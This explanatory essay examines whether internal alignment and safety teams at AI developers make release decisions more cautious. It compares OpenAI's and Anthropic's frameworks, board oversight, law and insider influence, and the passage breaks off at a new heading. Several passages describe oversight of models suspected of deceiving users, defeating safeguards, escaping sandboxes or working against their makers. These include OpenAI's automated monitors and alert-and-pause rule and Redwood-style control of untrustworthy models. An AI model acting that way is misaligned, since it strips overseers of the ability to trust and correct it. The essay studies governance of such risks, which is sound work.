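# Do AI companies' internal alignment teams make release decisions more cautious?

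## Who tests, who advises and who decides before a release

At companies that build large AI models, the alignment team studies and tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including whether it deceives users, cheats on tasks or acts outside its instructions. This team is part of a wider safety team, which also examines misuse by customers, dangerous capabilities such as the ability to help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and the safeguards against both. Before the company releases a new model, the safety team tests it and gives advice.

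People disagree about what the advice achieves. Some think safety staff inform the executives, who decide, while others think they restrain their employers from inside. More sceptical observers think they mainly protect the company's reputation and make release easier. Which view fits depends partly on the staff's formal powers. Advisory authority is the right to be heard before someone else decides. Stop authority is the right to halt a release or other activity without first getting an executive's consent. Judging by developers' published rules, safety staff have a good deal of advisory authority and very little stop authority.

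### From a trained model to a public one

Training a large model takes weeks or months, and the developer saves copies along the way, called snapshots or checkpoints. When the model comes out, the developer usually publishes a system card, a report on the model's tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview mentions several snapshots and a "helpful only" version without any safeguards. Testers can use the version without safeguards to learn what a person could get out of the model after getting past its refusals, and the final snapshot to learn what customers will encounter. A fault in an early snapshot may have disappeared by the end of training, or it may have become harder to see.

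Developers first decide whether to deploy a new model internally, which means giving it to their own employees and connecting it to their own systems, well before any public launch. Anthropic opened an early version of Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour alignment review, and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. It had ordered the review because it feared that the model might damage internal infrastructure, a risk that a decision about public access would not remove.

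OpenAI's November post *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the path to release into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments). Employees then use it for practical work, and finally people outside the company get access. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next.

A company's safety framework, its published rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards, shows most clearly what happens in such a review. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every covered model first goes through automated tests. For each test, staff set in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a danger threshold. If the result leaves doubt, the company can order a "deep dive", such as attacks on the model by human experts, laboratory studies or an outside evaluation.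 Testers use a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, with the best available supporting software, to approximate what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

The results go into a Capabilities Report. If the model looks dangerous enough to need protection, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists how severe harm could occur, the protection against each possibility, the evidence that it works, and the remaining risk. Advisers read the reports and make a recommendation, an executive decides, and the company publishes its account.

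OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasoning for the deployment decision, but it does not promise to publish the advisers' recommendation. Employees may ask for a summary of the recommendation, within limits for sensitive information. A member of the public who reads the system card will usually not learn whether the executive followed or overrode the advice.

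### What counts as caution, and what counts as an effect

A release decision is a choice to ship, delay, restrict, add safeguards to or cancel a model, whether for use inside or outside the company. A cautious company may ship later, as OpenAI says it did when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to meet its safety standards. It may offer the model only to selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. It may ship to everybody but with filters and monitoring, or cancel the model. It may also limit what its own staff and systems do with the model, which outsiders are unlikely to notice. Some of these measures hurt the company much more than others. A filter that is ready on launch day annoys some users, whereas cancelling a model wastes all the money spent on training it.

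A company can make a cautious decision for reasons unrelated to its safety team. The team's counterfactual effect is the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the team. If a model ships three weeks late because of a finding by the alignment team, the effect is a three-week delay. If the company lacked the computing power to serve customers any sooner, the effect is zero, even if the company attributes the delay to safety. The effect can also be negative, because a team that builds convincing safeguards may enable the company to ship a model that its lawyers would otherwise have blocked.

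A developer without an alignment team would still employ lawyers and security engineers, and would still fear lawsuits and angry customers, so the team's contribution is only what it adds to those pressures. Some of that contribution does not show up in the release decision. If researchers find a fault and train it out before the decision, the chief executive never has to decide whether to release a model with that fault. Formal powers are therefore only part of the evidence, but they show who could have blocked a release.

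### OpenAI

At OpenAI the reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of leaders from several parts of the company. The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose other conditions. Its recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone they designate. Leadership makes the final decision on whether to deploy and accepts any remaining risk. Under OpenAI's framework, leadership may also decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster".

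The group advises OpenAI's leadership, which also appoints its members for one-year terms, decides whether to reappoint them, and picks the chair, who makes the final decision within the group. Members who want another term have some reason to be selective about when they oppose leadership. OpenAI also expects the group to strive for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

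Besides offering opinions, the group approves the threat models, settles doubtful cases about whether the framework applies, and determines whether a model has reached the "High" or "Critical" capability threshold. High capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical capability opens unprecedented ones. OpenAI has promised not to deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and a Critical model also requires safeguards during development. Once the group has classified a model as High, a chief executive who wants to release it has to accept that the safeguards are good enough or break a public promise, which gives the group some leverage but far less than the authority to stop a release.

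OpenAI's framework gives alignment staff less leverage than colleagues who test for weapons or hacking. Its thresholds cover biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Undermining safeguards and deliberately underperforming on tests are in a secondary list of research categories, which have no thresholds. If a model reaches High or Critical in one of the main categories, staff must also report on safeguards against misalignment. Someone who finds a model below those levels lying to its users can raise the matter, but can't cite a threshold in the framework.

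OpenAI has announced changes to these rules. After what it calls the Hugging Face incident in July 2026, named after a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI concluded that sandboxing alone could not contain highly capable models. On 7 August, it determined that its coming model Astra might have Critical cyber capability. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework. Axios described this as a rewrite in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI appeared to have published no successor by early December, so the April 2025 version still stands.

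The November post keeps both the Safety Advisory Group and the board committee above it, but its wording is looser than the framework's. OpenAI writes in the post that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group, whereas the framework makes the group responsible for reviewing every deployment in scope. This could be careless drafting, but if the new framework adopts the phrase, the group will lose some of its guaranteed role in reviewing deployments.

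The Astra case also shows how much discretion the current framework leaves OpenAI. For Critical cyber capability, the framework requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. OpenAI halted only some of its work. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model earns rewards for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, and it left many Astra workloads paused until they met a stricter security standard. Other Astra training and evaluation that already met the standard could continue. OpenAI can argue that it had specified the safeguards by then and that the evidence on Astra was preliminary, but whether or not that is right, the company itself chose how far the halt would reach.

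#### The board committee

The Safety and Security Committee sits above the chief executive and belongs to the board of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's business. Its role seems modest in the Preparedness Framework. It can observe the process, ask for reports and review decisions, which the board may reverse. The committee has firmer powers under the agreements OpenAI made in October 2025, when it turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object.

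Under the memorandum that the California Attorney General (2025) and OpenAI signed, the committee may require mitigation measures, up to and including halting a model's release, "even... where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The committee can therefore halt the release of a model that passes the Preparedness Framework. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same power among the commitments that Delaware obtained. The California memorandum adds a contract between the nonprofit and the company that gives the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

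Other terms protect the committee's independence. On safety and security questions, its members and the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not stockholders' financial interests. The committee's chair, initially the Carnegie Mellon professor Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's, but he can attend the company board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI must notify the California Attorney General before making any material change to the committee's authority, and neither party can end the memorandum alone.

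This is full authority to stop a release, but directors hold it. An alignment researcher who wants a release stopped has to persuade the committee, which must learn of the problem in time. The committee also had little separation from management at first. When OpenAI signed, Kolter was the only nonprofit director without a seat on the company's board, and the company agreed to have at least one more within a year.

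#### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's staff have one power to stop a model's activity themselves, which the company described in August 2026. Automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. These check the model's actions and visible reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destruction or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a case being flagged. A likely breach of a critical security boundary triggers an alert of the highest priority, which pages the safety, security and research teams. They are "expected to pause the activity" unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

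Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports a stricter version of the rule, in which the procedures call for an immediate pause. Under either wording, a question that staff cannot settle in time is enough to stop the run. They do not have to show that the model is doing something dangerous, and no executive has to agree first.

OpenAI requires this monitoring only for reinforcement learning and for evaluations that involve tools, in models at least as capable as its model Sol, though for Astra it extended the requirement to every use with tools. The rule applies to running a model and doesn't cover the decision to release it. A team that has stopped a training run at night has no right to stop the launch of the finished model, because the chief executive makes that decision. The research team also helps judge the alert, and it may well be the team that wants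 the run to continue. Even when there are no alerts, the monitoring uses computing power, which OpenAI puts at roughly 20% of what the monitored activity uses.

### Anthropic

Anthropic (2026) released the third version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026 and calls it voluntary. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is charged with carrying out the policy, stand between the testers and the board. The policy centres on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes regularly to explain how dangerous it believes its models are. When it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must publicly discuss how the new model changes the analysis.

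Some Risk Reports also go to a second set of overseers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the company's management, must both approve the report if Anthropic bases a decision to proceed partly on marginal risk, meaning the danger its model adds to what already exists in the world. An independent third party reviews the report if the model meets a very high bar of capability and Anthropic has significantly redacted the report. Since version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, Anthropic must brief the Trust regularly, and the Trust can request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve the choice of reviewers.

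These checks mostly concern whether Anthropic has described the risk honestly, and do less to determine whether it may go ahead. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use the reports to signal that risk across the industry is unacceptably high while still deciding to proceed. Critics object that the new version drops earlier promises to slow or stop unilaterally.

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, the first model to go through the new process, more than its formal rules required. The company concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low, but testing had shown that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic therefore kept the model from general release and gave it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. According to a footnote in the system card, the Responsible Scaling Policy did not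 require this restriction.

Anthropic says the testers' findings shaped the decision, which suggests that staff can influence a release without a formal veto. But no rule required the restriction, so executives were free to refuse it. The card's overview of the decision also uses "we" throughout, without separating those who recommended the restriction from those who approved it.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
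|---|---|---|
| Main framework | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (April 2025) | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 (February 2026, revised in April) |
| Advice before release | Safety Advisory Group, on the basis of two written reports | Staff assessments, which feed into Risk Reports and system cards |
| Decision | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
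| Check from above | A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a release | Board and Trust must approve a Risk Report that relies partly on marginal risk |
| **Stop authority among staff** | **Paged teams are expected to pause monitored activity they cannot clear in 30 minutes**; no equivalent for a public launch | The Responsible Scaling Officer shares in the decision; testers advise |

### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

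The other large developers have similar frameworks. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve such frameworks as they stood in December 2025. All twelve provide for some internal or external oversight of how the company carries out its policy. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI state conditions under which they would halt a deployment. Google DeepMind and Meta also state conditions for halting development, but METR found none in xAI's policy.

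A commitment to halt development limits the company, but it helps a safety team only if someone on the team can invoke it. Meta says that if a model reaches the critical risk threshold and the danger cannot be mitigated, "we will stop development". This is a strong promise, but it leaves open who assesses the model and whether a tester who believes it has crossed the threshold can make anyone act. xAI's document is more tentative, describing thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize".

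The frameworks also differ in what they count as a danger, which may be the more important difference for alignment staff. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines Critical Capability Levels for misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment. These are the points at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. xAI's framework covers loss of control as well as malicious use. For Meta's framework, METR lists only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. An alignment researcher who finds a model working against its operators can therefore cite a category in the company's own rules at Google DeepMind but, going by METR's comparison, would have to argue for caution without one at Meta.

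### What the law adds

Until recently, a developer that departed from its framework risked nothing worse than embarrassment. California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, now requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it conspicuously on its website, implement it and comply with it, according to the provision METR quotes. The framework must describe, among other things, the thresholds the company uses to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study that scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, notes that new legislation increasingly treats these documents as a way to hold companies accountable from outside.

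The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI similarly requires its signatories to define measurable tiers of model capability for each systemic risk, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. The aim is for a company to decide what the next danger level looks like before a model reaches it.

OpenAI addresses both regimes in a single document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document sets a much lower bar for grave risk. It covers a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, whereas the Preparedness Framework covers death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. The new document also has tiers for loss of control, most of them exploratory,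 which give alignment findings a place they do not have in the older framework.

Under this document, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Drawing on the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, it must write down why it considers the risk acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning might fail. On who decides, the document refers to the appendix of the Preparedness Framework, which assigns the decision to the chief executive. The provisions quoted here leave the deployment decision to the company and give its testers no veto, though outsiders can hold the company to the text.

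Internal deployment gets lighter treatment than external release. OpenAI applies its legal framework to externally deployed models but only "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi Mowshowitz relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment. If Calvin is right, that framework is least constraining during the weeks when only Anthropic's own staff and systems use a new model.

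## The view that safety teams inform and executives decide

At OpenAI and Anthropic, safety staff test models and advise executives, who decide whether to release them. There is a serious case for this arrangement, much of it drawn from banking and other industries that have managed large risks for longer, though a sceptic may see it as a way to keep safety staff weak.

### Why keep advice and decision apart

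A release decision involves more than the risks a safety team studies. Delay may send customers to a competitor with weaker safeguards, or leave them using an older model with known faults. It also costs money that the company may need for research. Someone has to weigh these effects against the danger of release and answer for the result to the board, the courts and the public. An alignment researcher may know better than anyone whether the model deceives its users, but still know little about these other effects. If researchers could block a release, they would control the outcome without having to answer for the consequences of the delay.

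Advisers who do not make the decision also find it easier to stay honest. Someone who approved a release has a stake in its having been safe and must admit a mistake to report a fault three weeks later, while an adviser can report the fault without that admission. Before a release, if an alarm automatically cancels the launch, testers will come under pressure over every borderline result and may start to demand more evidence before they raise an alarm. Testers who only advise can write that they see a 20% chance of serious trouble and let the executive decide whether that is too much.

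Finally, written advice leaves a record. An executive who receives a report that the model hides its actions from monitors can fix the model, delay it, or release it despite the report, which a regulator or court may read if harm follows. The team can therefore change the decision without the power to stop the release, provided it tells executives something they did not know and would find risky to ignore.

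### The three lines of defence

Many large companies build this separation into their structure with what risk managers call the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how an AI developer could do the same. The first line is the people who build and sell the product and manage the risks it creates. At an AI company, these would be the research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products. The second line gives them expert help and monitors and challenges how they handle risk. The third line is internal audit, a team independent of management that checks the work of the first two lines and reports to the board.

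An alignment team can have more than one role in this scheme. Schuett counts a company's lawyers as advisers if they only write opinions, and as part of the first line if they are responsible for making the company comply. By that test, alignment researchers who examine a finished model are advisers, but if they also trained it not to deceive or built its monitoring, they are judging their own work. Schuett was wary of giving technical safety teams the adviser's role, noting that they rarely consider themselves responsible for risk management.

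Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that advisers inside management also need internal auditors to check their assessments. Outside directors work part-time and depend on executives for information, and executives may tell them what they want to hear. A chief risk officer tells the board how large the risk is, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that estimate. A pause would cost an AI developer so much that everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Auditors could attend the meetings where staff interpret test results, and could challenge interpretations that look too convenient.

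Schuett uses GPT-4 to illustrate how this might slow a release. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and revision before releasing the model. Internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the methods and told the board. The board might then have had the company improve the methods and repeat the assessment, adding weeks or months. This is conjecture, but it suggests how people with no say over a release could still delay it.

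Auditors could also examine the decision process itself, including who may approve a release and who may override a safeguard. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, argue that such audits cost less than audits of the model and stay valid for longer, since people keep finding new ways around a model's safeguards. But they are less direct, because a company can follow a sound procedure and still misjudge a model. Gomez and colleagues also cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit could arrive about three launches late.

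There is little evidence that the three lines reduce risk. In a 2015 survey of more than 14,000 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. Yet Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risks to an acceptable level. The existing evidence covers only internal audit. For example, in a survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, managers of audited units perceived a greater decline in risk than managers of unaudited units, but the sample was small and the survey measured only perceptions.

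Critics of the model say advisers are too close to the people who make the profits, often lack the expertise to challenge them, and may not realise they see only what the builders choose to show. Several layers of checking can also create a false sense of security. Schuett replies that these faults mostly depend on how a company sets up the model. That may be right, but it makes the model hard to refute, because its defenders can blame any failure on how a company applied it.

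AI developers have published rules for only part of this structure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave ten of its twelve companies at least 50% for setting out how they decide whether to go ahead. Seven scored 10% or less for having someone whose job is to challenge management, and seven, including OpenAI, scored zero for internal audit. OpenAI shared the top score on challenge, 50%, because of its Safety Advisory Group. The scores appear to predate the current version of Anthropic's policy, and a company may do more in private than it publishes. Still, the standard case relies on advisers who challenge management and auditors who check, while most of these documents mainly describe how the company makes decisions.

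### A team that reports to a separate board

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) proposes keeping the people who test models separate from those who make the decisions, but taking the decisions away from executives. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues wrote it for Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals their developers did not intend. The proposal covers internal deployment of highly advanced models, where a check before public release would come too late.

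Under the proposal, a company would set up an Internal Deployment Team of technical and governance staff. Before other employees could use a new model, the team would test whether it schemes and can evade control. The team would then put technical limits on access and use, and write a report on the results and the protections. The report would go to an Internal Deployment Overseeing Board, which would question the findings, call in outside experts if unsure, and decide whether the company may use the model internally.

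If the board agreed, it would write a policy on who may use the model and for what. The policy might, for example, give security researchers full access and sales staff little or none. Afterward, the board could audit permissions, review how staff use the model, and ask the team for new tests as the model changes or people find new uses for it.

The company could appoint independent experts to the board. Once models raise national security concerns, the board could instead consist of government officials. Stix and colleagues prefer outsiders because they have fewer conflicts of interest than employees. Such a board would remove a weakness of the usual arrangement, in which advisers have to persuade an executive who wants the launch.

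The proposal has weaknesses of its own. The team would install some of the protections that it reports on, so it would partly be assessing its own work. Stix and colleagues also want the board to be able to review usage every day, which is a lot to ask of outside experts with other jobs. Most importantly, a board can decide only as long as nobody overrules or disbands it. Stix and colleagues concede this and point to OpenAI, where some of the directors who dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 soon had to resign.

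### What it costs to ignore the advice

The obvious objection to the standard view is that executives can ignore advice. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that a right to warn, audit or recommend a stop does not amount to control. They hold that control requires identifiable people who can detect a serious problem, challenge the decision and prevent or interrupt the action in time, and who are accountable if they fail to do so. By this definition, an alignment team that can only advise influences a release but does not control it.

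Defenders of the standard view can reply that ignoring advice has increasingly serious consequences, partly because of written records. Rosenbacke and colleagues themselves propose a strict kind of record. Before each consequential decision, the company would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still undo the decision. If an executive overrode a warning, the record would name that executive. An outside supervisor would read the whole record, and the public would read a summary. The supervisor would keep objectors' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely.

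If something later went badly wrong, reviewers would ask whether the executive's decision had been reasonable at the time. An executive who had ignored the safety team's warning would have no defence, whereas a written answer would provide one even if it proved mistaken. Executives would therefore have good reason to respond to the advice, though they could still reject it.

OpenAI has adopted some of this. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to document the reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group, along with the group's decision and reasoning. But the framework does not require the chief executive to answer the group's recommendation in writing, and the public usually sees only the company's reasons for a release.

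Even a complete record of objections may not show whether they could change a decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish answerability, the duty to explain a decision, from accountability, which also requires that a bad explanation have consequences. "If the record can change nothing, the name is decoration," they write. A company might also log objections only after it has decided, which would show that someone listened but not that the objections could have mattered. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how many decisions changed after a challenge, which they consider more informative than the number of stops. That figure would come closer than anything in a system card to measuring how much difference a safety team makes.

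Published frameworks also give executives a reason not to ignore safety warnings, although a company can rewrite its promises. The law gives them further reasons. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that California's Attorney General can seek civil penalties from developers that do not comply with Senate Bill 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law also sets up reporting of critical safety incidents and extends protection for whistleblowers. Both make it more likely that a warning an executive ignored will become known outside the company.

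European rules regulate the release decision more directly. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that they require companies to explain in their model reports why they are proceeding with deployment. Gomez and colleagues explain that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice must also make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate, and report the results to the board or an equivalent body. The code is voluntary, but developers that do not follow it must show in some other way that they comply with the AI Act. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could demand information, request access to models or recall them.

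None of these provisions prohibits a company from overruling its safety team. The legal risk is greatest when the company also breaks its own rules or misleads the public about what it did.

Executives have less to fear from regulators when they reject advice about internal deployment, meaning what the company's own staff and systems may do with a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) contrasts AI with medicine, where American companies must submit detailed trial protocols to the regulator before and during testing. AI developers' obligations mostly begin at external release. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), it is still an open question whether the EU's AI Act applies to internal deployment at all.

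### An illustration with invented numbers

The standard view does not imply that better advice makes a company more cautious, although it is sometimes read that way. A simple example with invented figures shows why.

Suppose that releasing a model earns a firm 100 and that a serious flaw costs it 1,000. If the chance of a flaw is *p*, the firm expects to gain 100 − 1,000*p*, so it releases the model only if *p* is below 10%. Its safety team runs a review that catches 80% of serious flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models.

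If models have a 5% chance of a flaw, a firm with no review would release them all. Out of 1,000 such models, 50 are flawed and 950 are sound. The review raises an alarm on 40 of the flawed models and 95 of the sound ones, so a model that sets off an alarm has a 40 in 135 chance of being flawed, or about 30%. That is well above the threshold, so the firm holds it back. The team therefore makes the firm more cautious, reducing the number of flawed models released from 50 to 10, though the firm also holds back 95 sound ones.

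If the chance of a flaw is instead 15%, the firm would release nothing without a review. Out of 1,000 models, 150 have a flaw, and the review misses 30 of them. It also clears 765 of the 850 sound models. A model that the review clears has a 30 in 795 chance of being flawed, or about 4%, so the firm releases it. The team is as accurate as before, but its review now makes the firm less cautious, because 30 flawed models are released that would otherwise have been held.

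The review also raises the firm's expected profit by more in this second case, by about 50 per model compared with about 27 when the chance of a flaw was 5%. So a company may have a stronger commercial reason to pay for reviews that ease release.

Suppose the executives count the cost of a flaw as only 200 instead of the full amount, perhaps because most of the harm would fall on other people. Their threshold for holding the release rises to 50%. If the chance of a flaw starts at 5%, an alarm still raises it to 30%, but they now release the model anyway. The review doesn't change the decision, even though the team did its job and the executives understood the result. If the chance starts at 15%, these executives would have released without a review, but an alarm raises it to 59%, which is enough to make them hold. The review therefore makes them more cautious, whereas it made executives who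 counted the full cost less cautious.

| Chance of a flaw before review | Cost of a flaw, as executives count it | Without a review | After an alarm | After a clean result | Effect of the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | Release | 30%: hold | 1%: release | Adds caution |
| 15% | 1,000 | Hold | 59%: hold | 4%: release | Removes caution |
| 5% | 200 | Release | 30%: release | 1%: release | None |
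| 15% | 200 | Release | 59%: hold | 4%: release | Adds caution |

Advice changes the decision only when it moves the chance of a flaw across the decider's threshold. At the firm that counts the full 1,000, this review can change the decision if the chance beforehand is between about 1.4% and 33%. Below that range the firm releases despite an alarm, and above it the firm holds despite a clean result. Real executives can also fix the model and test it again, and they have no reliable figure for the chance of a flaw. Even so, to tell whether a team makes its company more cautious, one has to know what the executives would have done without the results and how much risk they accept, as well as how good the team's tests are.

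The example also shows roughly how much records and laws have to achieve. Executives who put the loss from a flaw at 200 would have to put it at about 340 before they would hold a model after an alarm raises the chance of a flaw to 30%. The prospect of penalties and of having to explain an ignored warning would have to add the other 140. But that prospect also gives these executives a reason not to order the review, since they would have released the model anyway and an alarm would only leave them with a damaging document. Written advice therefore restrains them only if they cannot avoid asking for it, so it matters that OpenAI's framework requires tests of every covered model before deployment.

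## The view that safety staff restrain their employers from inside

Some people think safety staff have real influence over release decisions, even though they have no vote. The executive who decides on a release chooses among options that other people have prepared. Safety staff pick many of the tests, help write the danger thresholds and build some of the safeguards. They also argue with colleagues, and they can resign.

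Most public defenders of this view work at AI developers or advise others on whether to work there. Holden Karnofsky, who advises Anthropic on preparing for risks from advanced AI, defended it in a July 2025 interview with the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He is married to Anthropic's president and warned that he was "not exactly a neutral party". Insiders like him know the companies well but have reason to think well of their own jobs, so it matters what evidence of their influence outsiders could check.

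### Choosing the tests and writing the thresholds

A company can respond only to dangers that someone has looked for. Rohin Shah, head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can), told Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in an interview published in June 2026 that before any launch, the company checks whether the model tends to do harmful things such as helping with suicide notes or inciting violence. "If the numbers are sufficiently bad, we won't launch that model," Shah said. He is less keen on testing for dangerous abilities before every launch, because he thinks abilities grow fairly predictably. A model's tendency to misbehave, however, can change sharply between versions because it depends on small details of the later stages of training.

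If launches work this way, whoever chooses the tests and sets the pass mark has some control over launches. But they have that control only if the company sticks to the pass mark after seeing the result, and if a model could fail the tests. Shah described a rule. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a model failed a test that the safety team had introduced, and the company then delayed the launch or changed its form.

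Staff also write the analysis that executives read. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged there to be a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. Karnofsky co-wrote the report, two colleagues reviewed it internally, and METR reviewed it externally. Employees therefore produced Anthropic's assessment of its models, though in this case the assessment gave the company little reason to withdraw any of them.

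Thresholds may give staff more influence. In 2023 Karnofsky worked with METR and the researcher Paul Christiano on the idea behind today's safety frameworks. He says such rules can act as a "forcing function". After Anthropic adopted its policy, its security team said it needed more staff to comply, and got them. Anthropic also prioritized Constitutional Classifiers, which make a model's refusals much harder to get around, while working to meet its own standard for protection against chemical and biological weapons. In both cases the spending followed the rule, as one would expect if the rule mattered. A company worried about bioweapons might have paid for the classifiers anyway, but Karnofsky finds it hard to imagine a fast-moving company taking every necessary step without a written policy.

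The method depends on the company feeling bound by what it wrote. Karnofsky thinks it works best when a target is demanding but achievable, and less well when the only way to comply is to stop. Shah is more doubtful, and argues in the full 80,000 Hours transcript that a company that wants to get out of a published commitment will do so. He cites Anthropic, which used the word "commit" freely in its first policy and later removed much of that language. Shah approves of the change because research keeps altering which precautions are best.

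The people who write thresholds may also want to relax them. Much of Karnofsky's job in 2025 was thinking about how to revise the Responsible Scaling Policy. Although he was concerned about catastrophe, he wanted to "get rid of some of this unilateral pause stuff", since he thought a company that stopped while its rivals carried on would achieve little. Version 3 of the policy came out seven months later, with the weaker promises that critics complained about. It is unclear how much his advice contributed. He would say that vaguer, more realistic targets restrain a company better, because people inside keep asking whether it is meeting them.

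### Finding problems early and having a fix ready

Safety staff are often the first to learn that a model has a fault. Their findings can change a launch if they reach someone with authority in time. An internal report dated before the plan changed would be evidence of this. Staff are more likely to influence the decision if they can also offer a fix, because the executive then has an alternative to shipping the model as it is or holding it back.

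Karnofsky puts most of his hope in such fixes. He wants safety staff to do the expensive development early so that the finished measure adds little to the "safety tax", the field's term for the extra cost of making a model safe. He compares this to the subsidised research that made solar power competitive. Once a measure is inexpensive to use, other companies may copy it, including some that would never have paid to develop it.

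A filter in the finished product is weak evidence that safety staff made the release more cautious, because a working filter can also let a company launch sooner. Judging its effect requires some evidence of what the company planned to do before the filter was ready.

Even a willing company can adopt only a few such measures at a time. Shah told Wiblin that Google DeepMind has to produce a single set of model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements, including speed, languages and following instructions. A change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage any of the others. Filters outside the model are easier to update, but they can't fix everything. Shah says his team's bottleneck used to be deciding what to do and is now getting it into the product, and that the team has a greater need for people who will "do the obvious thing and land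 it".

In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) considers a harder case, a rushed developer that doesn't much care about safety but has ten employees who take seriously the risk that a model might work against its makers. Shlegeris, whose group Redwood Research studies ways to control untrustworthy models, assumes the ten have very little political capital. At most, they can make it easier for the company to tolerate them than to fire them. Their measures can use only a little of the company's computing power, perhaps 3%, and must not make anyone else's work harder. Even so, Shlegeris thinks ten thoughtful people could substantially reduce the danger.

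Shah disputed this in the comments. In his experience, almost everything useful disrupts other people's work, and he thought 0.3% of the computing power was more realistic than 3%. He also doubted that ten randomly chosen safety researchers would accomplish much, and Shlegeris's side agreed that some of the ten would need unusual political skill. Another commenter worried that a company might silo its teams. Shah replied that information already flows badly in any fast-moving organisation of more than a thousand people unless someone works to prevent that.

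Shah and Shlegeris disagree less than they appear to. Shah accepted that the ten could probably monitor models inside the company by reviewing their activity afterwards, and that even 0.3% would be enough for useful safety work. Neither describes a group that could stop a launch. If Shlegeris is right, much of such staff's effect would be on how the company uses its models internally, which outsiders would rarely see.

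### Persuading colleagues

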